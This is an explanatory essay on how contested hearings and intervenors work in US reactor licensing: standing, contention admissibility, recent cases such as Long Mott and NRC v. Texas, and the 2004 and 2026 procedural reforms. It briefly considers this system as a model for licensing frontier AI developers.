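# Public hearings and intervenors in reactor licensing as a model for licensing frontier AI developers

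## What is a contested reactor hearing, and why does US law provide one?

A contested reactor hearing is a proceeding, run much like a trial, in which an outside party disputes specific points of an application for a reactor license. A panel of administrative judges presides within the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. Anyone whose interests a license may affect can ask for a hearing. Congress created this right in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies.

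### From application to objection

In 2026, TerraPower received an NRC permit to build a reactor near the small town of Kemmerer, Wyoming. It was the first construction permit for a commercial reactor in nearly ten years, according to *Just Nuclear*, a law review article by Righetti, Lewis and colleagues on how fairly the United States decides where reactors go.

Lutz and White (2024) describe the usual process in *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, a guide from the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The company, as the applicant, talks to the NRC informally, sometimes at length, and then files. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, enter it in a public docket and promptly issue a notice that people may ask for a hearing. The staff then begin their own safety review to decide whether the reactor, as designed and operated, would give "reasonable assurance of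 adequate protection" to workers, the public and the environment. This review goes ahead whether or not anyone objects. The company can go through the process twice, first for a construction permit and later for an operating license, or apply for a single combined license.

Suppose a neighbor who lives fifteen miles from the site reads the notice and believes the company has underestimated how high the river can rise. She files a petition. In February 2026, before the NRC finished rewriting its rules, the agency's *Public Involvement in Hearings* gave the usual deadline as 60 days. She has to show that the license could harm her (standing) and put forward at least one contention, a specific and supported claim that the application or its review is wrong or incomplete. She is a petitioner until the judges rule on her request. If they admit her, she becomes an intervenor, a full party to the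 case alongside the company.

Real petitions have looked much like hers. A case in the Environmental Law Reporter (1974) involved a November 1972 petition on behalf of citizens of Minneapolis-St. Paul and Northfield, Minnesota. The petitioners invoked the 1954 Act and said that some of them, whom they named, lived in the zone that a major accident at the plant would gravely contaminate.

### Who decides what

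The NRC staff evaluate the whole application, but a licensing board rules on the neighbor's claim. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel, a standing body within the NRC, assigns the board's judges, normally three. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires one to know how to conduct administrative proceedings and the other two to have technical or other qualifications suited to the issues. The board first decides whether to admit the neighbor to the case. If it does, it takes evidence on her flood contention and rules on it, but does not review the rest of the application. The judges are NRC employees, but Righetti and colleagues note that the agency's rules and federal administrative law make them independent of the staff.

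The Commission sits above the board and has up to five members, whom the president appoints. It sets the NRC's policy, hears appeals from the boards and makes the agency's final decisions. Any further challenge goes to the federal courts of appeals, which have exclusive jurisdiction over the NRC's final licensing orders, according to a Justice Department brief. The judges review whether the agency stayed within the law and gave adequate reasons, but they do not redo its engineering analysis.

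The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, examines reactor hazards and reports to the Commission in public, but its role is only advisory. For decades it reviewed every application for a reactor license. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that narrows its work to safety-significant matters, such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee is relevant here mainly because of something its members wrote in 1956.

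### Where the right came from

Under the first Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946, the US government owned all fissionable material and the plants that made or used it, and it kept information about the technology secret under a new legal category called "restricted data". The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put weapons first and left civilian uses for later, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the NRC.

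The 1954 Act changed that. Congress now wanted a private nuclear industry, and it told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The NRC's *Our History* concedes that protecting the public without holding back the industry was a difficult goal, especially when the industry was new. The same Act contained Section 189a, the source of the hearing right. When the agency proposes to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a license, it "shall grant a hearing upon the request of any person" whose interest the proceeding may affect, and it must admit that person as a party. (Righetti and colleagues trace the right to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, but the amendment notes in the U.S. Code put it twenty years earlier. The 1974 law created the NRC, which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975.)

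Within two years a group of labor unions had used the new right. In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company sought a permit for a reactor at Lagoona Beach, on Lake Erie, about thirty miles southwest of Detroit. The plant, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. In June 1956 the AEC's own safeguards committee reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC issued the construction permit that summer anyway, reasoning that the company could settle the open questions before it asked to operate the plant.

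The unions intervened under Section 189, arguing that the reactor would put their members' health, safety and property at risk. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes what followed. The AEC held formal hearings and affirmed the permit in 1959. The unions appealed, and the court of appeals in Washington set the permit aside. In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the AEC could put off its definitive safety finding until the operating license stage.

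The unions lost, five years after the AEC issued the permit. But they forced the AEC to defend its decision on a public record and before two levels of court, when it had first made that decision without a hearing and despite its advisers' doubts. They could do this only because someone had noticed the permit and they had the lawyers and money to keep challenging it.

On September 2, 1957, without waiting for the courts, Congress ordered the AEC to hold a hearing on every application for a reactor license, after thirty days' notice, even if nobody had asked for one. The requirement was part of a law best known for limiting the industry's liability for accidents, and it is the origin of what lawyers now call the mandatory hearing. According to Righetti and colleagues, the AEC had been doing most of its licensing in private, and Congress meant the hearings to make the process more open and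 to teach the public about a technology that few people understood, including political appointees at the AEC.

The 1957 rule required a hearing even on unopposed applications, and Congress cut it back five years later. Under the amendments of August 29, 1962, a hearing is mandatory for the construction permit. After that hearing, the agency may issue the operating license on thirty days' notice without another, unless an affected person requests one. The same law created the licensing boards. Congress has since narrowed the right to a hearing slightly. From 1983, for example, the NRC could put an amendment to an operating license into effect while a hearing request was pending, provided it found that the change involved "no significant hazards consideration". The U.S. Code still contains the central provision of 1954, a hearing on request for any affected person.

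### Five ways to speak, and one way to be a party

A person who is worried about a reactor has several ways to tell the NRC so, and it is easy to confuse them.

The simplest way to take part is to send a written comment. Anyone can do this when the NRC invites comments, without having to prove a stake in the outcome. Many of these invitations come during the environmental review. The NRC's *Public Involvement in Licensing* explains that the staff also hold meetings near the site during this review to ask local people which issues to study.

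Under a 2021 policy that Righetti and colleagues describe, the NRC holds some public meetings mainly to let people watch its staff talk with a company, some to inform people and take questions, and some to collect their views. At the first kind, people may ask the staff questions at set points on the agenda, but the staff do not have to answer. The safeguards committee also lets members of the public speak at its meetings, but does not have to reply.

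A limited appearance statement is part of the hearing itself. Once a board has agreed to hold a contested hearing, it may let people who are not parties state their position, aloud or in writing. The NRC says they "may not otherwise participate", so they cannot introduce an expert's report or answer the company's witnesses.

The mandatory hearing is among the weakest of these forms for the public, despite its name. Its purpose is to check that the NRC staff did their review properly, so the discussion has traditionally been between the staff, the applicant and whoever presides. Members of the public could watch and send in written statements. A mandatory hearing can finish without anyone in the room arguing against the license. In June 2026 the NRC moved these hearings to the early part of the review, when it expects public input to be more useful (Exchange Monitor, 2026).

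The neighbor becomes a party only in a contested hearing. She may then present evidence on the contentions the board has admitted, and the board has to decide them. If she loses, she can appeal to the Commission and then to a court of appeals, because federal law allows a "party aggrieved" by the agency's order to seek review there. Someone who only sent a comment cannot appeal this way. A petitioner whom the NRC refuses to admit can still ask a court to review the refusal, as the group Beyond Nuclear did unsuccessfully in a case decided in 2024.

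The NRC has to give a commenter's views some consideration, but it has to rule on the point a party raises and give reasons that a court can examine.

In exchange, she is limited to a narrower subject. Righetti and colleagues argue that contested hearings are of limited use for public participation because they exclude people without standing and topics not material to the license, and because even local governments may struggle to frame a technical contention without expert help. That seems right, and a resident who thinks the county should have no reactor at all, or who distrusts the company, will get further at a town meeting. But the criticism treats the hearing as a forum for general discussion, and Congress gave the affected person something closer to a lawsuit. The 1954 Act doesn't settle whether that is what most affected people want.

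The NRC has just changed its hearing procedure. It published its proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), on March 3 and announced the final rule on October 30. Under the final rule, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, whereas boards used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review. The rule applies to hearing opportunities that open on or after its effective date, thirty days after publication, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC can change the timetable and format of hearings, but only Congress can repeal the right to one.

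### Legitimacy, and the comparison with AI

Defenders of the hearings often say that they make licensing more legitimate. Legitimacy here means the quality of a decision that gives people, including those who lose, reason to accept it, whether or not they do. Suppose the board rejects the neighbor's flood contention after she has seen the company's data, put her own hydrologist's evidence before the judges and read their explanation. She may still be furious, but she has a reason to accept the license that she would have lacked if the NRC had mailed her a form letter. Conversely, a town that wants the jobs may welcome a reactor that officials approved in secret, but its support would not fix the way they decided. Surveys can measure acceptance, but judging legitimacy requires an argument about the procedure, namely who could speak, what they could see, and whether anyone had to answer them.

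The same question arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI license would be government permission that such a company needed before it trained or released a frontier model, or before it operated at all. The United States has no general AI license, although some members of Congress have proposed bills that point toward one. As with reactors, a private company would ask officials to approve a technology whose failures could hurt people who had no part in building it, and the company would hold most of the evidence, much of it technical. A right like the one in Section 189a would let some of those people contest the license before independent judges. But a reactor stays in one place, so the NRC can identify who lives nearby. It is much harder to identify the people a model could affect, because it can be in use across the world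 within hours of its release.

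## Who may intervene, and what must they show?

A petitioner must show standing and submit an admissible contention. The NRC has based the first requirement on the word "interest" in Section 189a and the second on the word "request", though the section spells out neither test. *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*, an NRC paper written for the commissioners, traces how the agency developed these readings.

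Unless otherwise stated, what follows describes the rules in force before the 2026 final rule took effect on December 3. The final rule seems to have left the tests for standing and for the quality of contentions largely intact. According to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors, it does not change either.

### Standing

The early regulations did little more than repeat the statute. The Commission gave "interest" a firmer meaning in 1976, in a case about Portland General Electric's proposed Pebble Springs plant in Oregon. Article III of the Constitution allows federal courts to hear only people with a real stake in a dispute. The Commission noted that this limit does not bind agencies, but it adopted the courts' approach. It reasoned that hearings benefit from the "concrete adverseness" of someone who may suffer if the agency gets the decision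 wrong.

So a board asks roughly what a federal court would ask:

- **Injury:** does the petitioner face a harm that is particular to her, and actual or imminent?
- **Causation:** can she trace that harm to the license she is challenging?
- **Redress:** would a ruling in her favor probably prevent or repair it?
- **Zone of interests:** is it the kind of harm that the governing statute protects people against?

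The neighbor who fears that a flooded reactor will contaminate her land can answer yes to all of these questions. If she objected only to the look of the cooling towers, she might still have an injury, but a statute concerned purely with safety would not cover it. (The Commission used much the same example in 1976.) She would need to rely on another law, such as the National Environmental Policy Act.

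An organization can rely on the standing of its members. It must name at least one member who would have standing individually and who has authorized it to act. The interest at stake must be germane to the organization's purpose, and the case must not require the member to join individually.

A grievance that everyone shares does not give a person standing. In 1992 a board considering a waste site in Utah, run by a company called Envirocare, gave as examples a broad public interest in regulation, an interest in developing cheap energy, and the interest of a customer who pays electricity bills. Someone in Ohio who thinks nuclear power is a mistake may be right and may care a great deal, but the NRC turns him away because millions of people could say the same. Under the reasoning in Pebble Springs, standing is meant to identify opponents with something of their own to lose, and a complaint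 that applies equally to every citizen doesn't do that. He can still send comments or petition the agency to change its rules.

Any number of people living near a reactor can have standing, because the physical danger falls on each of them in a particular place. The Ohioan lacks standing because his only connection to the reactor is his opinion of it.

A petitioner with standing can raise issues beyond her own injury. In a 2009 case about a uranium mine in Nebraska, the Commission held that such a petitioner may pursue any admissible contention that could lead to denial of the license. A neighbor who has standing because of her land can therefore argue about the fuel or the company's finances.

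### The 50-mile presumption

It is hard to prove an injury from an accident that hasn't happened. When a company wants to build or operate a power reactor, or renew its license, the NRC's boards therefore presume that anyone who lives or often spends time within about 50 miles of the reactor has standing. They presume the same for some license amendments.

The idea goes back at least to 1973, when an appeal board considering the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota declined to say that people in Minneapolis and Northfield, 30 to 40 miles away, lived too far away to have an interest. Citizens of both communities had petitioned in November 1972. The distance the NRC later settled on roughly matches the radius of the zone in which emergency planners prepare for contaminated food and water.

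In 2009 the companies behind two proposed reactors, Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland and Fermi 3 in Michigan, asked the Commission to drop the presumption. They argued that courts had tightened the rules on standing since the 1970s and now required an "actual or imminent" injury. They said a person 40 miles away faced only a hypothetical harm, because a serious release of radiation was very unlikely.

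The Commission refused in both cases. It called the presumption a shortcut that did not conflict with the courts' requirements. In its view, people within 50 miles would face a realistic threat if a release occurred, however unlikely the release. It added that the presumption had worked for decades.

This reading of what federal courts require is open to argument, because the Commission assumes the accident and then asks whom it would hurt. The licensing board in Calvert Cliffs had given a more practical reason for the presumption. When petitions are due, the only estimate of accident risk is usually the one in the company's own application. If a petitioner had to show that an accident was likely enough, she would have to defeat the company's safety case before being admitted to the hearing where she was supposed to contest it. The board also noted that the NRC could keep the presumption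 even if courts would not, since its hearings are governed by Section 189a rather than Article III.

### Admission without standing

The Pebble Springs decision also allowed boards to admit someone who failed the standing test but had something useful to contribute, which lawyers call discretionary intervention. For example, a retired engineer who lives 300 miles away might have found a flaw in the cooling design. In her favor, a board could weigh how much she would help build a sound record, what interest she had in the case, and how an order might affect that interest. Against her, it would consider whether she could protect her interest in other ways, whether an existing party already represented it, and whether she would broaden or delay the proceeding.

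James Tourtellotte, a senior NRC hearing lawyer, complained in 1981 that boards used this power too freely and did not explain their decisions. The regulatory reform task force he chaired recommended abolishing it the following year. The Commission instead kept discretionary intervention, and in 2004 it wrote the factors into its regulations and added a restriction. A board could now admit someone this way only if another petitioner had already established standing and an admissible contention, so the engineer could no longer cause a hearing herself. The Commission described the procedure as extraordinary.

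In March 2026 the NRC proposed to end it. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the agency's reasons: boards had rarely granted such requests, reviewing them used resources with little effect on outcomes, and the Atomic Energy Act did not require it.

It is unclear whether the final rule abolished discretionary intervention. Gayed lists several proposals that the NRC dropped between March and October, and this is not among them, which suggests that the rule did abolish it. His remark that standing is unchanged doesn't settle the matter, since discretionary intervention was for people who lacked standing. Newsroom America's report of the NRC's announcement doesn't mention it. If boards granted these requests as rarely as the agency says, few petitioners will be affected either way. But abolition would shut out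 experts who don't live near the reactor, and they are among the people most likely to find a technical mistake.

### The six requirements for a contention

Most of the difficulty comes from the contention test, which has six general requirements under 10 CFR 2.309(f)(1). The examples below are invented and continue with the neighbor's claim about the river.

| What the petitioner must do | A flood claim that meets it | A claim that fails |
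|---|---|---|
| State a specific issue of law or fact | "The flood level used in the design is three feet too low" | "The river makes this site dangerous" |
| Briefly explain the basis | "The company's records stop in 2005, and the river has risen higher since" | The same figure with no reason behind it |
| Stay within the scope of the proceeding | The claim concerns this reactor on this site | "The country should build wind farms instead" |
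| Raise something material to a finding the NRC must make | The flood level affects whether the NRC can find the design safe | "The application misspells the name of the river" |
| Give supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | A hydrologist's report, with the river readings she relied on | A hydrologist's one-line statement that the company is wrong |
| Show a genuine dispute with the application | She cites the section that sets the flood level and explains the error | She attacks a flood wall that the company never proposed |

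A contention that misses any one of these fails, as three judges explained in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026), a decision about a planned reactor in Texas. The petitioner does not have to prove her claim at this stage, and the judges may read her evidence in a favorable light. But they cannot write the contention for her or search the regulations for the one she had in mind.

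A contention is easier to raise when it claims that an application omits something the law requires. The petitioner then only has to identify the omission and show why the material was required. But the company can end the dispute by supplying the missing document.

### The looser test before 1989

Before 1989, the neighbor would have had to show much less. The regulations required her to state the basis of each contention "with reasonable specificity", but boards could not ask whether any evidence supported it. A petitioner could meet the standard by copying contentions from a case about a different reactor. Some intervenors had no evidence of their own and hoped to build a case by cross-examining the company's witnesses, which the Commission called a "fishing expedition".

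Pressure for change grew after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave petitioners many new issues to raise. Congress worried that finished plants would stand idle while long hearings continued, and a House report directed the NRC to make "fundamental changes" so that hearings dealt with genuine disputes between qualified people.

The standard example of the old system is the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, where petitioners proposed 500 contentions. The board admitted 60 for discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. After two years of negotiation, the parties litigated about 10.

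The board rejected 88 percent of the proposed contentions even under the loose test. The greater burden came afterward, when the parties spent two years narrowing 60 contentions to 10. This is also only one case, and the NRC history uses it to explain why the agency tightened its rules. We can't infer from it how a typical hearing went, or how many of the 50 contentions that dropped out raised real problems that the company quietly fixed.

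### Judge Cotter's alternative

Tourtellotte and the NRC staff wanted to raise the threshold by requiring a petitioner to state the facts or expert opinions behind her claim and point to a genuine dispute with the application. These two requirements are essentially the last two rows of the table above.

B. Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing board panel, agreed that boards were hearing too many weak claims, but he saw different causes. In a 1982 law review article, he argued that boards needed more power to throw out hopeless contentions, much as federal judges can dismiss a complaint that states no valid legal claim. He also thought petitioners had to file their contentions too early. Contentions were due when the company applied, before the NRC staff had published any evaluation, so everyone ended up arguing about an incomplete record. He wanted them due no earlier than sixty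 days before the staff issued its safety report.

The Commission took part of his advice. Its 1989 rule gave boards the power of dismissal alongside the higher threshold, but rejected later filing. The agency reasoned that a safety hearing should test whether the application meets the rules, not the quality of the staff's work. It also wanted to identify disputes early, and noted that petitioners could add or amend contentions when staff documents differed significantly from the application.

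The more than 150 comments on the proposal were sharply divided. Opponents said it would be virtually impossible to get a contention admitted. The Commission replied that petitioners didn't have to make their whole case at the start, only to say what facts or opinions they already had, "be it one fact or opinion or many". A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1990. In 2004 the Commission said petitioners had generally been able to meet the standard, though the NRC history gives no figures to support this.

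Cotter's point about timing is still persuasive. A higher threshold makes petitioners read the application closely, which is reasonable, but it doesn't address applications that keep changing afterward. The Long Mott case shows how this can happen.

### The petition against the Long Mott reactors

In March 2025 Long Mott Energy applied for a permit to build four small reactors in Calhoun County, Texas. The design, called the Xe-100, uses gas as a coolant in place of water. On June 10 the NRC announced that people could ask for a hearing, and on August 11 a local conservation group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, did so with four public contentions. (It later added a fifth, which drew on confidential material and which the board rejected in a separate decision.)

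The company replied that Waterkeeper had no standing and no admissible contention. The NRC staff said the group had standing and that narrow parts of three contentions were admissible. After reading these answers, Waterkeeper withdrew its second contention, about severe accidents. A federal government shutdown then stopped the case for 43 days. The board heard oral argument on December 8 and ruled on January 22, 2026, about five months after the group filed. All of this took place under the old rules.

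To establish standing, four members swore that they lived within 50 miles of the site. One has a farm and cattle ranch less than four miles from it. The company argued that the 50-mile presumption was meant for large water-cooled reactors and made no sense for this design, because its passive safety features would prevent a meltdown even if the site lost all outside power.

The judges found this argument "not unreasonable" but applied the presumption, saying that only the Commission could change its precedent. They also objected that the company was asking them to accept its safety claims to keep out the people who wanted to dispute those claims. The four reactors together would produce 800 megawatts of heat, about half as much as the smallest commercial reactor in the country and forty times as much as the largest research reactor.

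The 50-mile presumption may not last in its present form. The judges noted that the NRC staff had given preliminary approval to an emergency planning zone of only a quarter mile around TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer. If the agency comes to accept that the new designs pose little danger beyond the site, there will be less reason to presume standing for people within 50 miles. The judges warned that proving standing could then become a "resource intensive and potentially exclusionary barrier", and advised future petitioners not to rely on the presumption alone.

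**Containment.** Waterkeeper's first contention challenged how the design would contain radioactive material during an accident. Most reactors sit inside a sealed building for this purpose, but Long Mott would depend heavily on its TRISO fuel, in which layers of carbon and silicon-based material surround the uranium. The group's expert, Edwin Lyman, said that temperatures could stay above 1,800 degrees Celsius in a loss-of-coolant accident, while tests had shown the fuel to be stable only up to 1,600.

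The board rejected the contention, although its subject seems to belong in a safety hearing. The group had cited the application only twice, accused the company of failing to meet a design criterion that the company was not proposing to use, and treated the NRC's guidance documents as binding law. It had also failed to address the company's reasons for requesting an exemption from one of the rules in question.

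Waterkeeper had complained that the application contained no schedule for finishing the fuel tests, and the company then filed one. The group argued that no schedule could work, because similar tests had taken ten years and the company planned to finish construction by 2033. The judges called this argument speculation.

The third contention, about money, succeeded at least in part. NRC rules require an applicant to show that it can pay for construction, on the theory that a company short of money may skimp on safety. Long Mott Energy wanted an exemption and a looser standard. To get the exemption, it had to show a "special circumstance". It offered two: that the rule did not serve safety, and that the NRC had once considered relaxing it.

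Waterkeeper pointed out that the Commission had never adopted the relaxed rule, and the judges agreed that this raised a genuine dispute. They added that the company's safety argument would apply to every applicant, so it was hard to see what was special about this one. They also found that Waterkeeper had properly questioned whether the company could meet even the relaxed standard without extra conditions on its permit. The company said the Department of Energy would cover half the cost, but it hadn't included the award in its application.

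The fourth contention, on environmental effects, failed. More generally, the judges said that Waterkeeper did well when it tied a particular regulation to a particular part of the application, but badly when it raised broad concerns about nuclear power or small reactors, of a kind that "could be cut-and-pasted into any number of petitions".

A petitioner needs only one admissible contention to intervene, so Waterkeeper was admitted. But under the admissibility test, the judges accepted a dispute about financial paperwork and rejected an expert's warning that fuel might overheat. They had sound reasons, since they can't hold a hearing on a design criterion that the company isn't using, and the NRC staff had to review the fuel anyway. Still, the result depended on how precisely the lawyers had drafted each claim, and little on how serious the danger was.

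The case also supports Cotter's complaint. Waterkeeper met its deadline by writing about a preliminary safety report that was not yet finished. Between September and December 2025 the company filed four supplements to the report, and some of the new material led the staff to change its position on parts of the petition. Waterkeeper responded with three motions to amend its contentions or add new ones, including one about the fuel tests. The board had not yet decided any of the three when it issued its January ruling.

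The NRC's March 2026 proposal would have required participants to say more about the merits of each contention in their first filings. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NRC also planned to rule on standing and contentions separately. Gayed reports that the final rule dropped both ideas and that people can still represent themselves.

### How many petitions succeed?

There seems to be no reliable historical count of the petitions or contentions that boards have admitted. The closest substitute is a forecast the NRC made to estimate the costs of its 2026 rule. According to Gayed, the agency expects hearing requests in 15 proceedings a year. It expects boards to grant requests in about 60 percent of them, and about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing.

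If the forecast is roughly right, admission is far from the impossibility that opponents of the 1989 rule feared. But the forecast covers all kinds of NRC licensing, including small changes to existing licenses. It also counts proceedings rather than contentions, so a proceeding is a success even if the board admits only part of one contention. Long Mott would count as a success, although the board admitted only part of one of Waterkeeper's five contentions. The forecast also leaves out everyone who looked at the requirements and decided not to file.

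### Why admission also decides who can sue

In June 2025 the Supreme Court made admission as an intervenor more valuable. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* concerned a license the NRC granted in 2021 to Interim Storage Partners, a company that wanted to store used reactor fuel in Andrews County, in west Texas. Texas had sent the NRC comments objecting to the plan but had not asked to intervene. Fasken Land and Minerals, a business with oil and gas interests in the region, had asked to intervene, but the NRC refused. Fasken challenged that refusal in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost.

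Both then challenged the license itself in a different appeals court, arguing that federal law did not allow the NRC to license a private storage site far from any reactor. The court ruled for them and threw out the license.

The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, without deciding whether the license was legal. Federal law allows a "party aggrieved" to challenge a license, and Justice Kavanaugh held for the majority that only the applicant and successful intervenors can qualify, which excluded both Texas and Fasken. Fasken was entitled to have a court review the NRC's decision to deny it intervention, and a court had already done so. The majority also rejected the argument that the challengers could sue anyway because the NRC had acted wholly outside its powers, since intervention had offered them another way to get into court.

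Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought that Texas and Fasken had become parties simply by taking part in the licensing, and that the agency's own intervention rules should not control who may challenge it in court. He would also have held the license unlawful, because Congress had provided for used fuel to stay at reactors or go to federal sites.

The majority's reading fits the statute better. Section 189a requires the NRC to admit affected people as parties, and that requirement would have little purpose if anyone who wrote a letter were already a party. But Gorsuch identified a real problem, which is that the contention rules the NRC wrote to keep its hearings focused now also largely determine who can ask a court whether a license is legal.

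How serious that is depends on what courts do when the NRC excludes someone, and the litigation over a similar storage site offers some evidence. Holtec, a nuclear equipment company, wanted to store used fuel in southeastern New Mexico. The group Beyond Nuclear petitioned to intervene, arguing that Holtec's plans allowed for the Department of Energy to take ownership of the fuel, which the law did not then permit. The NRC agreed that this would be illegal but rejected the contention. It found no genuine dispute because Holtec could use the license to store fuel that private companies still owned.

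The appeals court in Washington upheld that decision in 2024. The judges did consider Beyond Nuclear's legal argument, as the majority in the Texas case would expect, but only to decide whether the NRC had been right to refuse a hearing.

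## What happens after a challenge is admitted, and how long does it take?

If the licensing board admits the neighbor's claim that the reactor's designers underestimated how high the river can rise, the case moves toward an evidentiary hearing, where the board takes testimony and documents on the claim and decides it. Most of the work is done in writing before the hearing.

Until December 3, 2026, the stages ran as described below. They still do in any case whose hearing notice came out before that date.

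### From disclosure to decision

Disclosure comes first. Within about a month of the board's order, each side must, without being asked, name the experts it relies on and hand over or list the documents it holds that bear on the contention. The company would have to produce its river records and the calculations behind its flood level. It can withhold confidential material, but it must list what it withholds. The neighbor can then ask for a protective order, which would let her see the material if she agrees not to disclose it.

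Both sides have to keep their disclosures current. The 2004 rules required an update every 14 days, and the NRC's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012) changed this to once a month. The NRC staff also compile a hearing file, which holds the application, their correspondence with the company, and their own reports.

Some admitted contentions never reach a hearing. The company may redo the analysis or settle with the neighbor. Either side may also ask for summary disposition, a ruling without a hearing, arguing that the parties no longer disagree about any fact that matters.

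If the dispute remains unresolved, each party files sworn written testimony from its witnesses, along with exhibits and a statement of its position. The neighbor's hydrologist might testify that the river has risen three feet above the level in the company's records. The company's engineer would answer in writing, and the hydrologist could then reply. The parties also send the judges questions to ask the other side's witnesses. The judges keep these questions confidential so that the witnesses can't rehearse their answers.

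At the hearing, the judges do most of the questioning. They may use the neighbor's questions, rewrite them or ignore them. Afterward, each party proposes the findings it wants, and the board issues a written decision.

States, local governments and federally recognized tribes can join a hearing more easily. Under the eCFR's *Agency Rules of Practice and Procedure*, as of July 2026, they count as participants if they seek to take part as interested governments. A county can therefore offer evidence on the flood dispute without having its own contention admitted.

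### Who has to prove what

The company carries the burden of proof. The neighbor has to produce enough evidence to put the flood level in doubt, but she doesn't have to prove that the site will flood. The company must then show that its design probably meets the NRC's requirements. If the evidence is equally strong on both sides, the company should lose. On an environmental contention, the NRC staff have to defend their environmental review, because the National Environmental Policy Act places that duty on the agency.

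This is more favorable to intervenors than the admission stage, where the petitioner must satisfy all six requirements and can lose over a badly drafted claim. The advantage is limited in practice because the company has usually spent years on its analysis, and the staff may have accepted it. A neighbor who offers only doubts is unlikely to persuade three judges.

The board can reject her contention, refuse to authorize the license, or authorize it with conditions, such as a higher flood wall before the reactor operates. It can't tell the staff how to conduct the rest of their review. If the judges notice a serious safety problem that no party has raised, they need the Commission's permission to consider it.

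### Appeals

A party that loses can petition the Commission for review. The old rules allowed 25 days to file the petition. The Commission can decline, and it does not hold a second hearing on the facts. It usually looks for a clear factual error, a doubtful legal ruling, an important question of policy or an unfair procedure.

The company can also appeal near the start of the case if it believes the board should not have admitted the neighbor at all. But if the board admitted one of her contentions and rejected four, she normally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal the four rejections.

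After the Commission's final order, the challenger has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it. It may be too late to stop construction by then. As the NRC noted in its March 2026 proposal, a board's decision takes effect immediately by default, even while an appeal is pending. The company can therefore start building unless the challenger persuades the Commission or a court to suspend the license.

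### What intervenors lost in 2004

Before 2004, reactor hearings were much more like trials. Parties could question the other side's witnesses under oath before the hearing, send written questions that the other side had to answer, and cross-examine witnesses at the hearing itself.

The AEC once believed that the Atomic Energy Act required this kind of formal hearing in every case. The NRC came to think it didn't, because Section 189a grants "a hearing" without saying what kind. In 1998, according to the NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), it issued a policy statement advising boards on how to manage cases and finish them on time, and began to reexamine what the Act required. It also expected a lot of new work from applications for new plants and waste storage sites, license renewals, and license transfers caused by the restructuring of the electricity industry.

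The 2004 rule moved most reactor cases to a simpler procedure called Subpart L. Automatic disclosure replaced the advance questioning of witnesses, and the judges took over most of the questioning at the hearing. A party could cross-examine a witness only if the board decided that this was necessary for an adequate record. The NRC kept the older, trial-like procedure, Subpart G, for a few kinds of dispute, such as those that depend on whether an eyewitness is telling the truth. If the neighbor accused a supervisor of faking inspection records, her lawyer could probably still question him, but she could not count on cross-examination in a dispute about flood statistics.

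The most serious loss was cross-examination. When an engineer gives an evasive answer, a good lawyer can keep asking more specific questions until he admits, for example, that he never checked the older river gauges. Someone who submits questions in advance has to rely on the judges to notice the evasion, and they don't know her case as well as she does.

On the other hand, at least one of the judges usually has technical training and may question an engineer better than a lawyer would. Trial-type hearings are also expensive, and the neighbor has less money than the company. The old procedure most helped an intervenor with a skilled lawyer and no expert, who could use it for the kind of "fishing expedition" the Commission complained about in 1989.

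Citizens Awareness Network, a New England group critical of nuclear power, challenged the new rules in court with other organizations, but the federal appeals court in Boston upheld them in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004). The groups argued that Section 189a required a formal hearing "on the record", with the protections the Administrative Procedure Act requires for such hearings. The court didn't decide whether Section 189a required this, because it found that the new procedure provided those protections anyway.

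The Administrative Procedure Act gives parties no general right to demand documents or question witnesses before a hearing, so the NRC was free to cut back both. The Act protects cross-examination only as far as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. The NRC's lawyers told the court that the agency's own test, which allows cross-examination when it is needed for an adequate record, meant the same thing. The judges accepted this and found that the agency had given sufficient reasons for wanting faster and cheaper hearings. They also warned that if boards applied the test more strictly than the lawyers had promised, someone could challenge the rules again.

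The court approved the rules before boards had much experience applying them, and it relied partly on the NRC's description of how they would work. The decision establishes that the NRC may make judges the main questioners, but it is little evidence of whether judges find as many mistakes as an opposing lawyer would.

### The deadlines behind the 2026 rule

The 2004 reform did not make hearings quick. The NRC's model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, from the event that triggered it to the board's decision. On average the phase took "substantially longer", according to a passage of the final rule that Gayed quotes. In March 2026 the law firm Orrick still described the process as "formalistic, lengthy and costly", and argued that many of the disputes had little to do with safety or the environment. Orrick advises nuclear industry clients, so it is not a neutral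 judge of which disputes matter.

Much of the wait came from holding the evidentiary hearing only after the staff finished their review. A neighbor admitted in the first few months could wait a year or more to present her evidence, and the company could pass the staff's review and still face a hearing.

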